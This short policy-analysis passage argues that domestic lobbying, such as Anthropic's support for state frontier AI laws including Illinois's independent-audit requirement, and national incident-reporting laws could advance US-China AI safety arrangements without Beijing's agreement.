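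Domestic lobbying has changed the law more clearly than any other method. Anthropic supported frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, and the Illinois law will require independent audits from January 2028. Beijing's August conditions included third-party audits of American companies, so Illinois is slowly meeting a demand that the White House has left to companies' voluntary promises. Laws requiring companies to report incidents quickly to their own government could matter sooner, because the incident channel depends on those reports and the United States can pass such laws without China's agreement.
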